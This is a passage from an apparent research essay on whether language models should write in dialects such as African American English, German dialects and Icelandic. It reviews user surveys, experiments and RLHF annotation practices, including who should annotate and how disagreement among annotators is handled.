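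### When Black Americans want AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black American adults familiar with AAE, whom they recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants. They described seven situations to the participants. In some, the model talks to the user, for example as an assistant for work or personal tasks, a customer service bot, or an avatar that teaches an online course. In others, it completes the user's sentences in an email or a text message.

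For each situation, respondents chose one of five answers. Four were that the model should always use SAE, always use AAE, detect the user's variety and match it, or offer a setting for switching between the two. The fifth was no preference, as long as the system worked well.

Respondents most often wanted a model either to always use SAE or to offer a setting. They leaned toward SAE in formal or task-focused situations, including email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones, where they wanted to decide for themselves. They accepted automatic matching more readily in text messages than elsewhere, perhaps because the phone is finishing a sentence the user began, and an ending in another variety would sound odd.

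Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE. Their results support this for the people they asked, but wanting the option doesn't show which variety the model should use by default. People can also easily approve of an option in a survey and then never use it.

In a separate study, the researchers tested whether models can write convincing AAE. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral openings from transcribed interviews with Black Americans and from AAE tweets, and asked the models to continue them in AAE. Then 228 Black American annotators rated the models' continuations and the original human ones, without knowing which were which. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

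| Who wrote the continuation | Interviews: has AAE features | Interviews: mocks Black speech | Tweets: has AAE features | Tweets: mocks Black speech | Tweets: would offend me from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.99 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.66 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

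On average, annotators did not find the generated AAE mocking or offensive, except in Llama's tweets. The models' interview continuations also seemed to contain more AAE than the real speakers' words, which may be a sign of exaggeration. The tweets are a poor basis for comparison because annotators thought even the human-written ones lacked AAE features.

The averages also hide some bad cases. One annotator strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage full of respellings such as *fo'* and *tuh* made fun of Black speech. Each prompt also included examples of real AAE, and without them the models often refused or wrote something that did not fit. The annotators were mostly reading words that a model had written in the voice of a Black speaker, and they might have reacted differently to a chatbot that used the same words to address them.

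### Reactions to being imitated

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of ten varieties of English to rate replies to messages in their own variety. The speakers rated 879 replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for qualities such as warmth, condescension and stereotyping. In the same project, the researchers found that ChatGPT dropped most non-standard features from its replies.

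With no instruction about style, GPT-3.5's replies to messages in the eight non-standard varieties of English scored 19 percent worse on stereotyping and 25 percent worse on demeaning content than its replies to messages in standard American and British English. The messages came from different sources, including letters, tweets and texts, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap.

The effect of imitation is clearer because the researchers could compare replies to the same messages. When they told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, speakers of the non-standard varieties rated its replies 10 percent higher for stereotyping and 6 percent lower for comprehension. These speakers rated GPT-4's imitations higher for warmth and comprehension, but also another 14 percent higher for stereotyping. For the two standard varieties, stereotyping ratings rose 39 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4,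 so clumsy imitation seems to bother speakers of prestigious varieties too.

One Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me", while a Singaporean rater found one reply's exaggerated Singlish slightly cringeworthy. Better training data might satisfy the Singaporean, but it would not answer the objection of another rater, an AAE speaker, who was "somewhat disturbed" by the very idea of chatbots reproducing AAE.

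*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested how 498 AAE speakers reacted to an agent that used AAE and one that used SAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. Each agent offered help with one of the videos. For each question, participants decided whether to accept the agent's help before seeing its answer, based only on a friendly opening and an expression of moderate confidence.

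The analysis covered the roughly 400 participants who recognized the variety used by the African American English agent. They accepted help slightly more often from the Standard American English (SAE) agent (*d* = 0.12), trusted it somewhat more (0.19) and found it less frustrating (0.21). Their preference for SAE was stronger when they had to choose between the agents (0.44). In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of Queer slang showed no overall preference. They found the SAE agent less frustrating but felt more connected to the one that used slang.

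The experiment does not show that AAE speakers dislike AAE from chatbots in general. GPT-4 had translated the AAE phrases from standard English, the questions were in SAE, and the task was answering factual questions, a kind of task for which Sandoval and colleagues' respondents also leaned toward SAE. Some participants would probably have objected anyway. One disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

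A chatbot can also use a dialect without copying the user. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a system for generating conversations in several dialects of English. For the paper, native speakers compared 100 pairs of replies per dialect. One reply in each pair was in the dialect as a user might type it, and the other was in a version meant for an assistant. The speakers strongly preferred the assistant version, and one called the user version "too informal for the assistant response". Both versions were in dialect, so the result does not show whether the speakers would have preferred standard English to either.

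People seem more willing to hear a model use their own way of speaking than to read it. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), speakers of African American English rated text chatbots that used it no higher than ones that used Standard American English, but they preferred an African American voice for spoken chatbots. They were judging other people's conversations, which may feel different from having one. Participants in *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of AI voice services, also wanted voices with accents like theirs, and one suggested that Nigerians would find Nigerian voices easier to understand. Perhaps the difference arises because people accept standard grammar as normal in writing, while every voice has an accent.

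### Being understood and being answered

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's use of African American English (AAE) may still want to write to it in AAE. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools and watched them use two. Several complained that autocorrect changed their words when they texted friends. One expected it to change *fleek*, as in *on fleek* ("perfect"), to *flake*. Another said of such software, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

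Participants also wrote a passage in their natural style, which ChatGPT was asked to continue in the same style. One participant gave ChatGPT an "A for effort". Another found the result almost disrespectful and compared it to the way Black characters talked in films from the 1970s. But she suggested that an AI should understand AAE and perhaps reply in it, if it avoided stereotypes. Two others wanted replies in AAE to include more people.

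Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) had already measured this difference in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects in autumn 2023. Respondents rated how useful they would find various tools for their dialect, and the table shows the share who rated each one useful.

| Tool | Takes dialect but gives no dialect back | Produces dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
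| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |
| Speech-to-text | 61% (writes Standard German) | 58% (writes dialect) |

For both assistants and chatbots, respondents cared more about being understood than about being answered in dialect. Some worried that a program would not reproduce their dialect accurately. The gap was much smaller for speech-to-text, perhaps because the program writes down the speaker's words instead of generating its own.

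Spelling raises the same worry. Two thirds of the respondents wrote in dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, but 65 percent opposed a standard spelling for it and 59 percent opposed a spellchecker. Several said they spelled words to show exactly how people speak in their area, and did not want software to replace this with an arbitrary standard. A developer who wants a model to write in the dialect must still choose a spelling, though most of these speakers do not want one chosen for everyone.

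*Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked 76 speakers of Bavarian whether AI-generated answers contained dialect and whether they would use such answers in daily life. Speakers from Upper Bavaria, the home region of the author who had worked on the dialect, gave higher ratings than those from Lower Bavaria. A reply in Bavarian that pleases speakers from one region may therefore sound wrong to speakers from another.

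Opinions in the German survey also depended on the status of the dialect. Low German is officially recognized as a regional language and has several proposed spelling systems. The 58 respondents who speak it were more in favor of standard spelling, spellcheckers and chatbots that answer in dialect. The 46 Swiss respondents were less in favor of standard spelling and spellcheckers than most others, but 87 percent wanted voice assistants to understand their dialect. Dialects have high prestige in Switzerland, where people often reserve Standard German for writing.

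Nobody has asked most dialect speakers what they want from a model. Platzgummer and colleagues expect South Tyroleans to use Standard German with language tools, since they generally consider themselves proficient in it. They add that researchers haven't systematically studied how dialect output might be used there, and that surveys should include people learning the dialect. According to *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025), the same Arabic speaker may prefer Standard Arabic, a local dialect, English or French depending on the context, so researchers need to ask about each context separately.

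### How far these answers can settle the target

None of these studies used a random sample. Blaschke and colleagues spread their survey through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and 35 percent of their respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists favored chatbots that write in dialect more than the other respondents did. Excluding them barely changed which tools ranked highest, but the 34 percent of respondents who wanted chatbots to answer in dialect is probably too high for dialect speakers as a whole.

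Other samples are skewed toward people who attended college. Sandoval and colleagues' 104 respondents were all on an online research platform, and 81 had attended college. People with more formal education may have more practice with SAE and more need for it at work. Ten of the 13 people Basoah and colleagues interviewed were college graduates, and the researchers found participants partly through their own social networks.

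*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, with 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 languages. But respondents were recruited through professional networks that included language teachers, journalists and local-language ambassadors. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the importance of tools for their regional languages at 0.86 for search, 0.77 for translation and 0.66 for digital assistants. Priorities differed even among speakers of three Javanese dialects, so asking what Javanese speakers want may already be too broad.

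People also have trouble judging tools they have never used. The 169 Indonesians who were unfamiliar with digital assistants rated them 23 percent less important than the whole sample did. Only 14 percent of the German respondents knew of any language technology for their dialect, so many of the others were guessing what a good dialect chatbot would be like, and some may have pictured one that works badly. Blaschke and colleagues also asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether the respondent would use it, so some people may have answered with other speakers' needs in mind.

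Watching what people do may not avoid these problems, because users adapt to the tools they have. For example, they may type in whichever script a chatbot handles better. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole (Papiamentu in Curaçao, Papiamento in Aruba). The students most often reported using the creole with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI.

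Before reporting these habits, each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and culture. Most messages in both were in English, although the share in the creole or Spanish rose from 15 percent in the first to 24 percent in the second. The chatbot had opened each conversation in English, and the students may have expected it to handle the creole badly. When it answered one student's Papiamentu message in Spanish, the student switched to English to demand "Speak Papiamentu!"

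Even a perfect survey would find that speakers in the same community disagree. A third of the German respondents wanted chatbots to answer in dialect, which is too large a minority to dismiss but doesn't justify giving everyone dialect. Communities also differ from one another, so a result from one is a poor guide to another. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) cites a survey in which six creole-speaking communities differed in how much they wanted language technology. It adds that some creoles have spelling norms with colonial associations, which can alienate speakers.

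### When stigma shapes the wish

One participant in Basoah and colleagues' experiment said that the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Someone who has heard this about their own speech since childhood may ask for SAE for that reason. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a desire that people have adjusted to limited or unjust circumstances. The usual example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If AAE speakers' wish for SAE is an adaptive preference, a developer who trains a model to satisfy it is treating the effects of prejudice as consent.

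This objection is plausible for some speakers, but others could give the same answers for different reasons. A person may want SAE in a work email because the recipient might think less of AAE. That is an adaptation to unfair circumstances, and the person need not believe that AAE is inferior. Others object to how badly models write AAE. Still others feel that a machine should not use a variety that belongs to a community, and they may value AAE very highly.

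The existing evidence doesn't clearly separate these motives. In the experiment, the researchers labeled only 1.6 percent of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE agent improper, compared with 15.6 percent as calling the SAE agent easy to understand and 11.6 percent as calling it formal. But schooling may have taught people to hear SAE as clear and professional, so these comments could also reflect stigma. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, people rated replies to non-standard messages as more demeaning but also, on average, as 10 percent more respectful. The researchers suggest that standard English may have sounded respectful to the raters.

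Two results suggest that stigma is not the whole explanation. Sandoval and colleagues' respondents were more open to AAE in casual settings, which would be surprising if most of them simply thought it bad English. Swiss German dialects have high prestige, so if stigma were the main reason German speakers did not want replies in dialect, the Swiss should have wanted them more than others did. Blaschke and colleagues report no significant difference for chatbots or voice assistants. With only 46 Swiss respondents, they could have missed one, and the Swiss habit of writing in Standard German complicates the comparison for chatbots.

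It is also hard to say which preferences the objection should disqualify, because people learn all their preferences about language from others, including an activist's wish for dialect and an SAE speaker's wish for SAE. A better test might be whether people would keep a preference if they knew that AAE has consistent grammar, had seen a model write it well, and faced no penalty for using it. Researchers could create the first two conditions in an experiment, but in a survey they could only ask people to imagine the third.

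Overriding a stated wish also shows disrespect. Suppose a developer decides that AAE speakers ask for SAE only because of stigma, and has a chatbot answer them in AAE anyway. The developer would be telling them which English they should want, much as their teachers did. The speakers would also be the ones harmed if an employer rejected a cover letter because it was in AAE. An SAE speaker who asked for SAE would not have to prove that the wish was their own.

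Developers can override speakers' wishes without noticing if they don't ask what speakers want. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* describes a team that adapted test questions for a model that answers in Moroccan Arabic. The team dropped questions it considered "too technical" and beyond what users would need. Some Moroccans may well want to discuss technical subjects in their dialect, and developers could not tell from the test whether the model can do this.

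Even when a survey favors SAE, respect for speakers' stated wishes does not justify leaving AAE out of training. Leaving it out would take away the choice that many of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents asked for. Respondents to the next such survey would also again judge AAE from a chatbot by poor examples.

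## Who should annotate, and what their judgments stand for

Developers seldom survey a community before training a model, and rely mostly on annotators' labels. An annotator who marks a reply in dialect as the worse of two may have applied the company's rules, reported what people in the region consider good writing, or expressed a personal preference for how a chatbot should address them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three models of what annotators are for in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under the *extension* model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every reply. They should choose what the designers would choose, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under the *evidence* model, annotators know something the designers don't, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community believes or prefers.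 Under the *authority* model, annotators' choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the company has agreed to follow.

Evidence gives a developer a reason to believe something, and better evidence can outweigh it. But if a company has promised to follow a vote, the voters' authority gives it a reason to act on the result, and it can't set the result aside because it thinks the voters were wrong.

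### One question under each model

Suppose a user in Alabama asks a chatbot about renewing a driver's license, and an annotator has to decide which of two replies with the same advice is better written. One says "You might should call the office before you drive over", and the other says "It would probably be a good idea to call the office before you drive over". The table applies Coyne's advice to this case, with invented wording for the questions.

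| Model | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who apply company policy reliably | Which reply best fits our style guide? | Designers' own answers; agreement between annotators | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know Southern English | Would a Southerner say this, and would it mean what the reply needs to say? | Agreement between annotators | Majority vote |
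| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of Southerners, or people who know their views well | Would people where you live want a chatbot to write this? | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | Share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of Southerners | Should the chatbot write to people here like this? | Neither designers' answers nor agreement | A rule that is fair to those who lose |

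Under the extension model, an annotator who says *might should* every day must still reject it if company policy requires Standard American English. If the policy is to match the user, an annotator who dislikes the phrase must choose it. OpenAI came close to this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne quotes its researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences", and reports that they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. When annotators disagree under the extension model, somebody has misread the policy or the policy is unclear.

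Asking which response is "better written" is too vague to have a correct answer, but a narrower question can have one. A Southerner could confirm that *might should* is normal, that *should might* sounds wrong, and that *might should* fits the advice. On such questions, agreement among annotators is a good sign that they are right, provided they know the variety. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns people who judge a yes-or-no question independently. If each of five annotators is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If the five are outsiders who take the phrase for a mistake, and each is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right about 32 percent of the time. Hiring more such outsiders would make the majority even less likely to be right, though they might agree with one another very well.

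If the question is what Southerners prefer, a 60 to 40 split among annotators may be the correct answer. The split doesn't show that anyone was careless, and a developer who removed annotators for disagreeing would lose the information they were hired to provide. Some projects use outsiders as stand-ins instead of sampling the community. For *ComPO* (2024), a study of how to adapt models to online communities, annotators who did not belong to a forum browsed its posts for five to ten minutes before judging replies on its behalf. That may be long enough to notice what a forum votes up, but learning a dialect takes longer.

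Low agreement doesn't make an exercise of authority less valid either, since a vote of 51 to 49 is as valid as a unanimous one. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point and adds that some philosophers doubt it. People who lose every vote on how a chatbot writes could reasonably ask for a different rule, and a developer can't tell from any agreement statistic whether they are right.

Designers can combine only some of these models. A company can't select annotators for agreeing with its style guide and then claim that Southerners chose the result, because that selection removed the independence that gave the annotators' judgments authority. Coyne calls such a claim *misattribution* and warns that it can make a company look less responsible for decisions it made. Vague instructions cause a more ordinary problem, *fragmentation*. If "better written" means company policy to one annotator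 and school grammar to another, the reward model learns from a mixture that represents nobody's view.

Small changes in the wording of a question can also affect annotators' judgments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people looking at the same outfits were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Annotators may likewise be more lenient when asked whether a reply "breaks the rules of English" than when asked only whether it contains non-standard grammar.

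Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own model. An evaluation of Estonian chat models in *EstLLM* (2026) used separate questions. Seventy-four computer science students, nearly all native speakers, compared replies on fluency, grammatical correctness and instruction following, then gave an overall preference. Their answers on grammar are reasonable evidence about standard Estonian, but their overall preferences are much weaker evidence of what Estonians want, because students on one university course are not a representative sample.

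For style, Coyne favors the extension model. Coyne argues that there is no fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that a company has something like a property right in how its product talks. This argument is convincing for excitement but less so for dialect, because the company did not create Southern English and a bad imitation would mock Southerners. Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes or values, which calls for evidence about preferences. Choosing a dialect seems closer to judging cultural appropriateness than to choosing between excited and neutral.

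### How annotators' backgrounds change their labels

Most of the evidence about annotators and dialect comes from research on offensive language, because websites have long used labeled posts to train automatic filters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to rate 1,351 tweets for offensiveness, with five workers per tweet. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or asked to think about the author's likely race.

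When workers were asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, they answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time if they had no extra information. This fell to 33.1 percent among workers who were told the tweet's dialect and 30.1 percent among those prompted to think about race. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the workers knew or had in mind. Knowing the dialect may have helped them interpret the tweets, but some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were White.

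*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined annotators' beliefs in two studies. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservatives and people who valued tradition rated posts in African American English as more offensive in the second study, but not in the first. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in either study. Only about 35 participants in the second study were Black, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

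Later accounts sometimes overstate these results. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. But the correlation in the first study was 0.089, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings. The correlation also held only for ratings of how racist the posts were, not how offensive.

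The 2021 studies also measured *language purism*, the belief that there is one correct way to use English. The researchers expected purists to rate AAE more harshly but found no significant link. But the scores of Perspective API, a widely used commercial filter, tracked purists' ratings of AAE posts more closely than other people's. A filter's scores can thus be closer to one group's ratings even when those ratings don't differ much from other annotators'.

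Newer studies support the view that annotators' group membership matters, though not always in the expected direction. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a post was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated posts targeting Black people as more toxic than members did, and posts targeting Asians as less toxic. The posts differed in what they said about a group, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

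Research on Arabic deals with dialect more directly. For *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, three native speakers from each of ten countries labeled the same 1,120 tweets. They judged whether each tweet would be valid in a dialect of their country and, if it might be, how dialectal it was. The Yemeni annotators differed from the others in where they drew the line between correct Modern Standard Arabic and ordinary colloquial language. So even whether a tweet counted as standard depended partly on where the annotator came from.

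Annotators probably disagree about some dialect text because they don't know the dialect well enough. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) examined 15 labeled Arabic datasets. In 8 of the 12 where the task wasn't identifying dialects, annotators agreed less as the text became more dialectal. In the three where it was, they agreed more, since a strongly dialectal sentence contains more clues. The paper advises sending strongly dialectal text to native speakers of the dialect. Discarding examples with low agreement, a common way to clean data, would instead tend to remove dialect text.

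Annotators in these studies did not judge which of two replies was better written. Judgments of offensiveness also depend on swearing and slurs, which most replies about driver's licenses do not contain. The studies show that annotators' backgrounds can change how they label dialect, but not how much those backgrounds change preference labels.

### Who belongs to the community

If background matters, the obvious remedy is to recruit annotators who represent the community, but this is circular. A developer needs a representative sample to learn how the community judges its language, and has to know who belongs to the community to draw that sample. People often decide who belongs partly by how someone speaks or judges speech, which is what the sample was supposed to reveal.

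A survey's result can depend on which group it samples, even if the sample perfectly represents that group. Suppose 1,000 people have some claim to a language variety. Of the 600 who live in the region and use it every day, 60 percent want chatbots to write it. Of the 250 who have moved abroad, 40 percent do, and of the 150 who learned it as adults, 20 percent do. The residents favor it by 360 to 240, but the whole group opposes it by 510 to 490.

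Real communities have all of these doubtful cases and others. In Iceland, second-language speakers make up 18 percent of the population. Some people understood a dialect as children but no longer speak it, and may care about it more because of that. Others speak what linguists would call AAE but reject the label, perhaps because they think of it as slang or simply as English. A recruiter who asks "Do you speak African American English?" will miss them. Recruiting Black Americans instead will produce a different group, because, as Sap and colleagues noted in 2019, many African Americans don't use AAE in every context, or at all, and some of its speakers are not African American.

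Projects usually adopt whatever boundary is easiest to check. *NADI 2024* used countries, which suits a competition about national dialects but would split Kurdish speakers among several states. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's researchers recruited about 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov for the Community Alignment dataset. Sampling by country of residence also leaves out the diaspora.

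How much the circle matters depends on which of Coyne's models the developer has in mind. It barely affects the extension model, since the company only needs people who can apply its policy. It is manageable when the question is about facts, because a person can show knowledge of a dialect without anyone deciding whether they belong to the community. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used annotators to check whether tweets sounded natural. The annotators also reported separately whether they identified as AAE speakers, which region's AAE they knew best, and how familiar they were with the written form. With those answers, a researcher can give more weight to people who know the relevant form without treating the others as outsiders.

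This circularity is hardest to avoid under the authority model. Political theorists call it the *boundary problem*: a group can't decide by vote who may vote, because someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. Researchers can at least record each annotator's connection to the variety and report the result under several boundaries. The dispute over membership affects the decision only if reasonable boundaries lead to different results, as in the invented case. The developer then has to choose a boundary and defend it.

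### Labels without a preference behind them

Even when the right people annotate, their labels may not express views they held before they were asked. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of opinion-survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. The paper also describes *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and *measurement artifacts*, which result from confusing tasks or careless reading. In this classification, only the remaining labels express genuine preferences.

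The researchers searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator had scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 20 percent of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The researchers also examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

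In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of requests. The choice of annotators can therefore change the outcome, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. The consistent annotators rated requests as more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

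People probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, but many choices of spelling and style don't make either reply clearly better. Most Americans have no settled view on *toward* and *towards*, but an annotator who sees two otherwise identical replies must still pick one. The same person may find *might should* friendly when imagining a text from a neighbor and careless when imagining a letter from a state office. On other choices, people hold strong and lasting views, as some Serbs do about Cyrillic and Latin letters.

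Annotators with no preference do limited damage if they answer at random, because their answers tend to cancel out over many labels. They do more if they fall back on the same habit. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 20 prefer a dialect reply, 10 prefer the standard one and 70 don't care. If the 70 choose at random, the dialect reply wins by about 55 to 45. If 80 percent of them choose the standard reply because it follows the grammar they learned at school, the dialect reply loses by 66 to 34. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it is a plausible way for a reward model to learn a preference for the standard that few of its annotators would defend.

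Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators some items twice, changing the wording and switching the order of replies. These tests would catch someone who picks at random between *toward* and *towards*, but not someone who applies a school rule out of habit and so gives the same answer every time. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would help with both problems, and asking for reasons would help more. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). A researcher could search such explanations for remarks about grammar and compare them with remarks about content.

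How serious the problem is again depends on what the labels are for. A non-attitude is worthless as evidence of what a community prefers. Under the extension model, annotators don't need a preference of their own, and inconsistent labels are mainly a sign that the style guide needs another rule. Under the authority model, a vote cast on a whim still counts, as it does in an election, though a company might hesitate to bind itself to the result if many votes were cast that way.

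### Speakers who trained models in their own language

A small language community often has no preference labels. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2024 study of Basque, therefore translated a public English dataset of almost 64,000 examples. GPT-4 had supplied the labels, so no Basque speaker had judged any of the replies, and the labels could not reflect how good the Basque was.

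In Iceland, by contrast, the software company Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, after the country's president and ministers met OpenAI's chief executive in 2022. *Head start for Icelandic* (2023), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education, describes this as the only one of six special GPT-4 projects to concern a nation's language. The volunteers saw four replies to each prompt, chose the best and edited it into an ideal answer. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, the aim was to teach the model "proper Icelandic grammar and cultural knowledge".

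This fits Coyne's evidence model, applied to facts. OpenAI needed people who knew Icelandic because its own staff could hardly have checked the answers. In one reply, GPT-4's *fersk hrein vindur* ("fresh clean wind") was corrected to *ferskur hreinn vindur* because the adjectives must match a masculine noun, and practically any Icelander would agree with the correction.

Other points of "proper" Icelandic are less settled. Many Icelanders say *mér langar* for "I want", which critics call "dative sickness". Schools teach *mig langar*, with the pronoun in a different case. A volunteer who changes *mér langar* to *mig langar* correctly reports what schools teach, but also takes a side on how Icelanders should speak. In such cases the volunteers apply the judgment of the people who codified the standard, which OpenAI had in effect adopted.

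The project doesn't fit the authority model. A company chose the volunteers, they were not a random sample of Icelanders, and OpenAI mentions no promise to be bound by their choices. The Icelandic government has used the language of authority elsewhere. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, says one aim of crowdsourcing is to give the public "a say in how models are aligned". Its examples are donated voice recordings and a planned campaign in which the public would judge toxic and biased language. The government that began the partnership can claim to speak for Icelanders because they elected it, but this does not automatically give the 40 volunteers the same claim.

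It is also hard to say how much the volunteers improved GPT-4's Icelandic. OpenAI wrote that the method gives results with just 100 examples, but that the model still made mistakes after one round. The volunteers' labels were only one part of the effort, since Iceland later made more than four billion words of text available to OpenAI, which used Icelandic text in GPT-4 Turbo and later models.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a later, more open Basque project, a 14-day event in which about 1,680 people compared replies and recorded 12,890 preferences. Basque speakers of any level could take part after reporting their proficiency and education. This let researchers compare the groups afterwards without deciding in advance who counts as a real speaker. But most participants were highly proficient and had a university degree, so the sample was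 not representative even though the event was open to all speakers. The organizers also offered prizes for activity, and had to ban people who clicked through comparisons to win them.

Participants voted separately on content and on the quality of the Basque, and could call either a tie. The team's largest model scored 1,083 for language, close to GPT-4o's 1,093, but 1,127 for content, against GPT-4o's 1,183. If participants had only been asked which reply was better, the results would not have shown that the model trailed mainly on content.

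## Keeping disagreement in the labels: perspectivist methods

Annotators often disagree about how to label the same sentence. Machine learning researchers have traditionally taken a majority vote and kept only the winning answer, called the *gold label*. They then treat it as the truth when training and testing models.

Suppose ten English speakers judge whether "The car needs washed" is acceptable English. Many Americans would insist on *needs washing* or *needs to be washed*, but the shorter form is ordinary in Scotland and around Pittsburgh. Six of the ten reject the sentence and four accept it. By majority vote, its gold label is "unacceptable", the same label it would get if all ten had rejected it, so a model trained on gold labels gets the same information in both cases.

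### What a majority vote discards

Voting makes sense if a question has a correct answer that annotators sometimes miss. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a more refined method that estimates the hidden correct answers and each annotator's error rates together, so that reliable annotators count for more. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace many later methods back to it. This method can give dialect speakers' answers too little weight. Other annotators will repeatedly outvote a Pittsburgher who accepts "needs washed", "needs fixed" and "wants fed". The method will then rate this person as less reliable and give their answers less weight, even on sentences that have nothing to do with dialect.

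Fleisig and colleagues argue that people who treat disagreement as noise confuse two meanings of *bias*. In statistics, annotators are biased if their labels are far from the average, whereas in everyday use bias means prejudice. The Pittsburgher is biased only in the statistical sense, and if the other annotators look down on the construction, the average reflects their prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues also object to a narrow idea of expertise. Developers recruit annotators for formal training or fluency but rarely for lived experience, although someone who grew up with a construction probably knows more about it than someone who has only seen teachers correct it.

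Majority labels leave out some people's views more than others. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that these labels disproportionately match those of white annotators. Many projects also let each person label as much as they like, so a few prolific workers can decide a large share of the votes.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed an alternative called *perspectivism*. In its *weak* form, researchers collect labels from many people and then reduce them to one label per item, often by a vote. In its *strong* form, they keep all the labels through training and testing. Under weak perspectivism, "needs washed" still ends up as "unacceptable", though ten votes are a better basis for that label than one or two. Under strong perspectivism,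 the four acceptances stay in the data. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) use the terms slightly differently, calling work weakly perspectivist if it collects and analyzes separate labels but doesn't train or test models on them.

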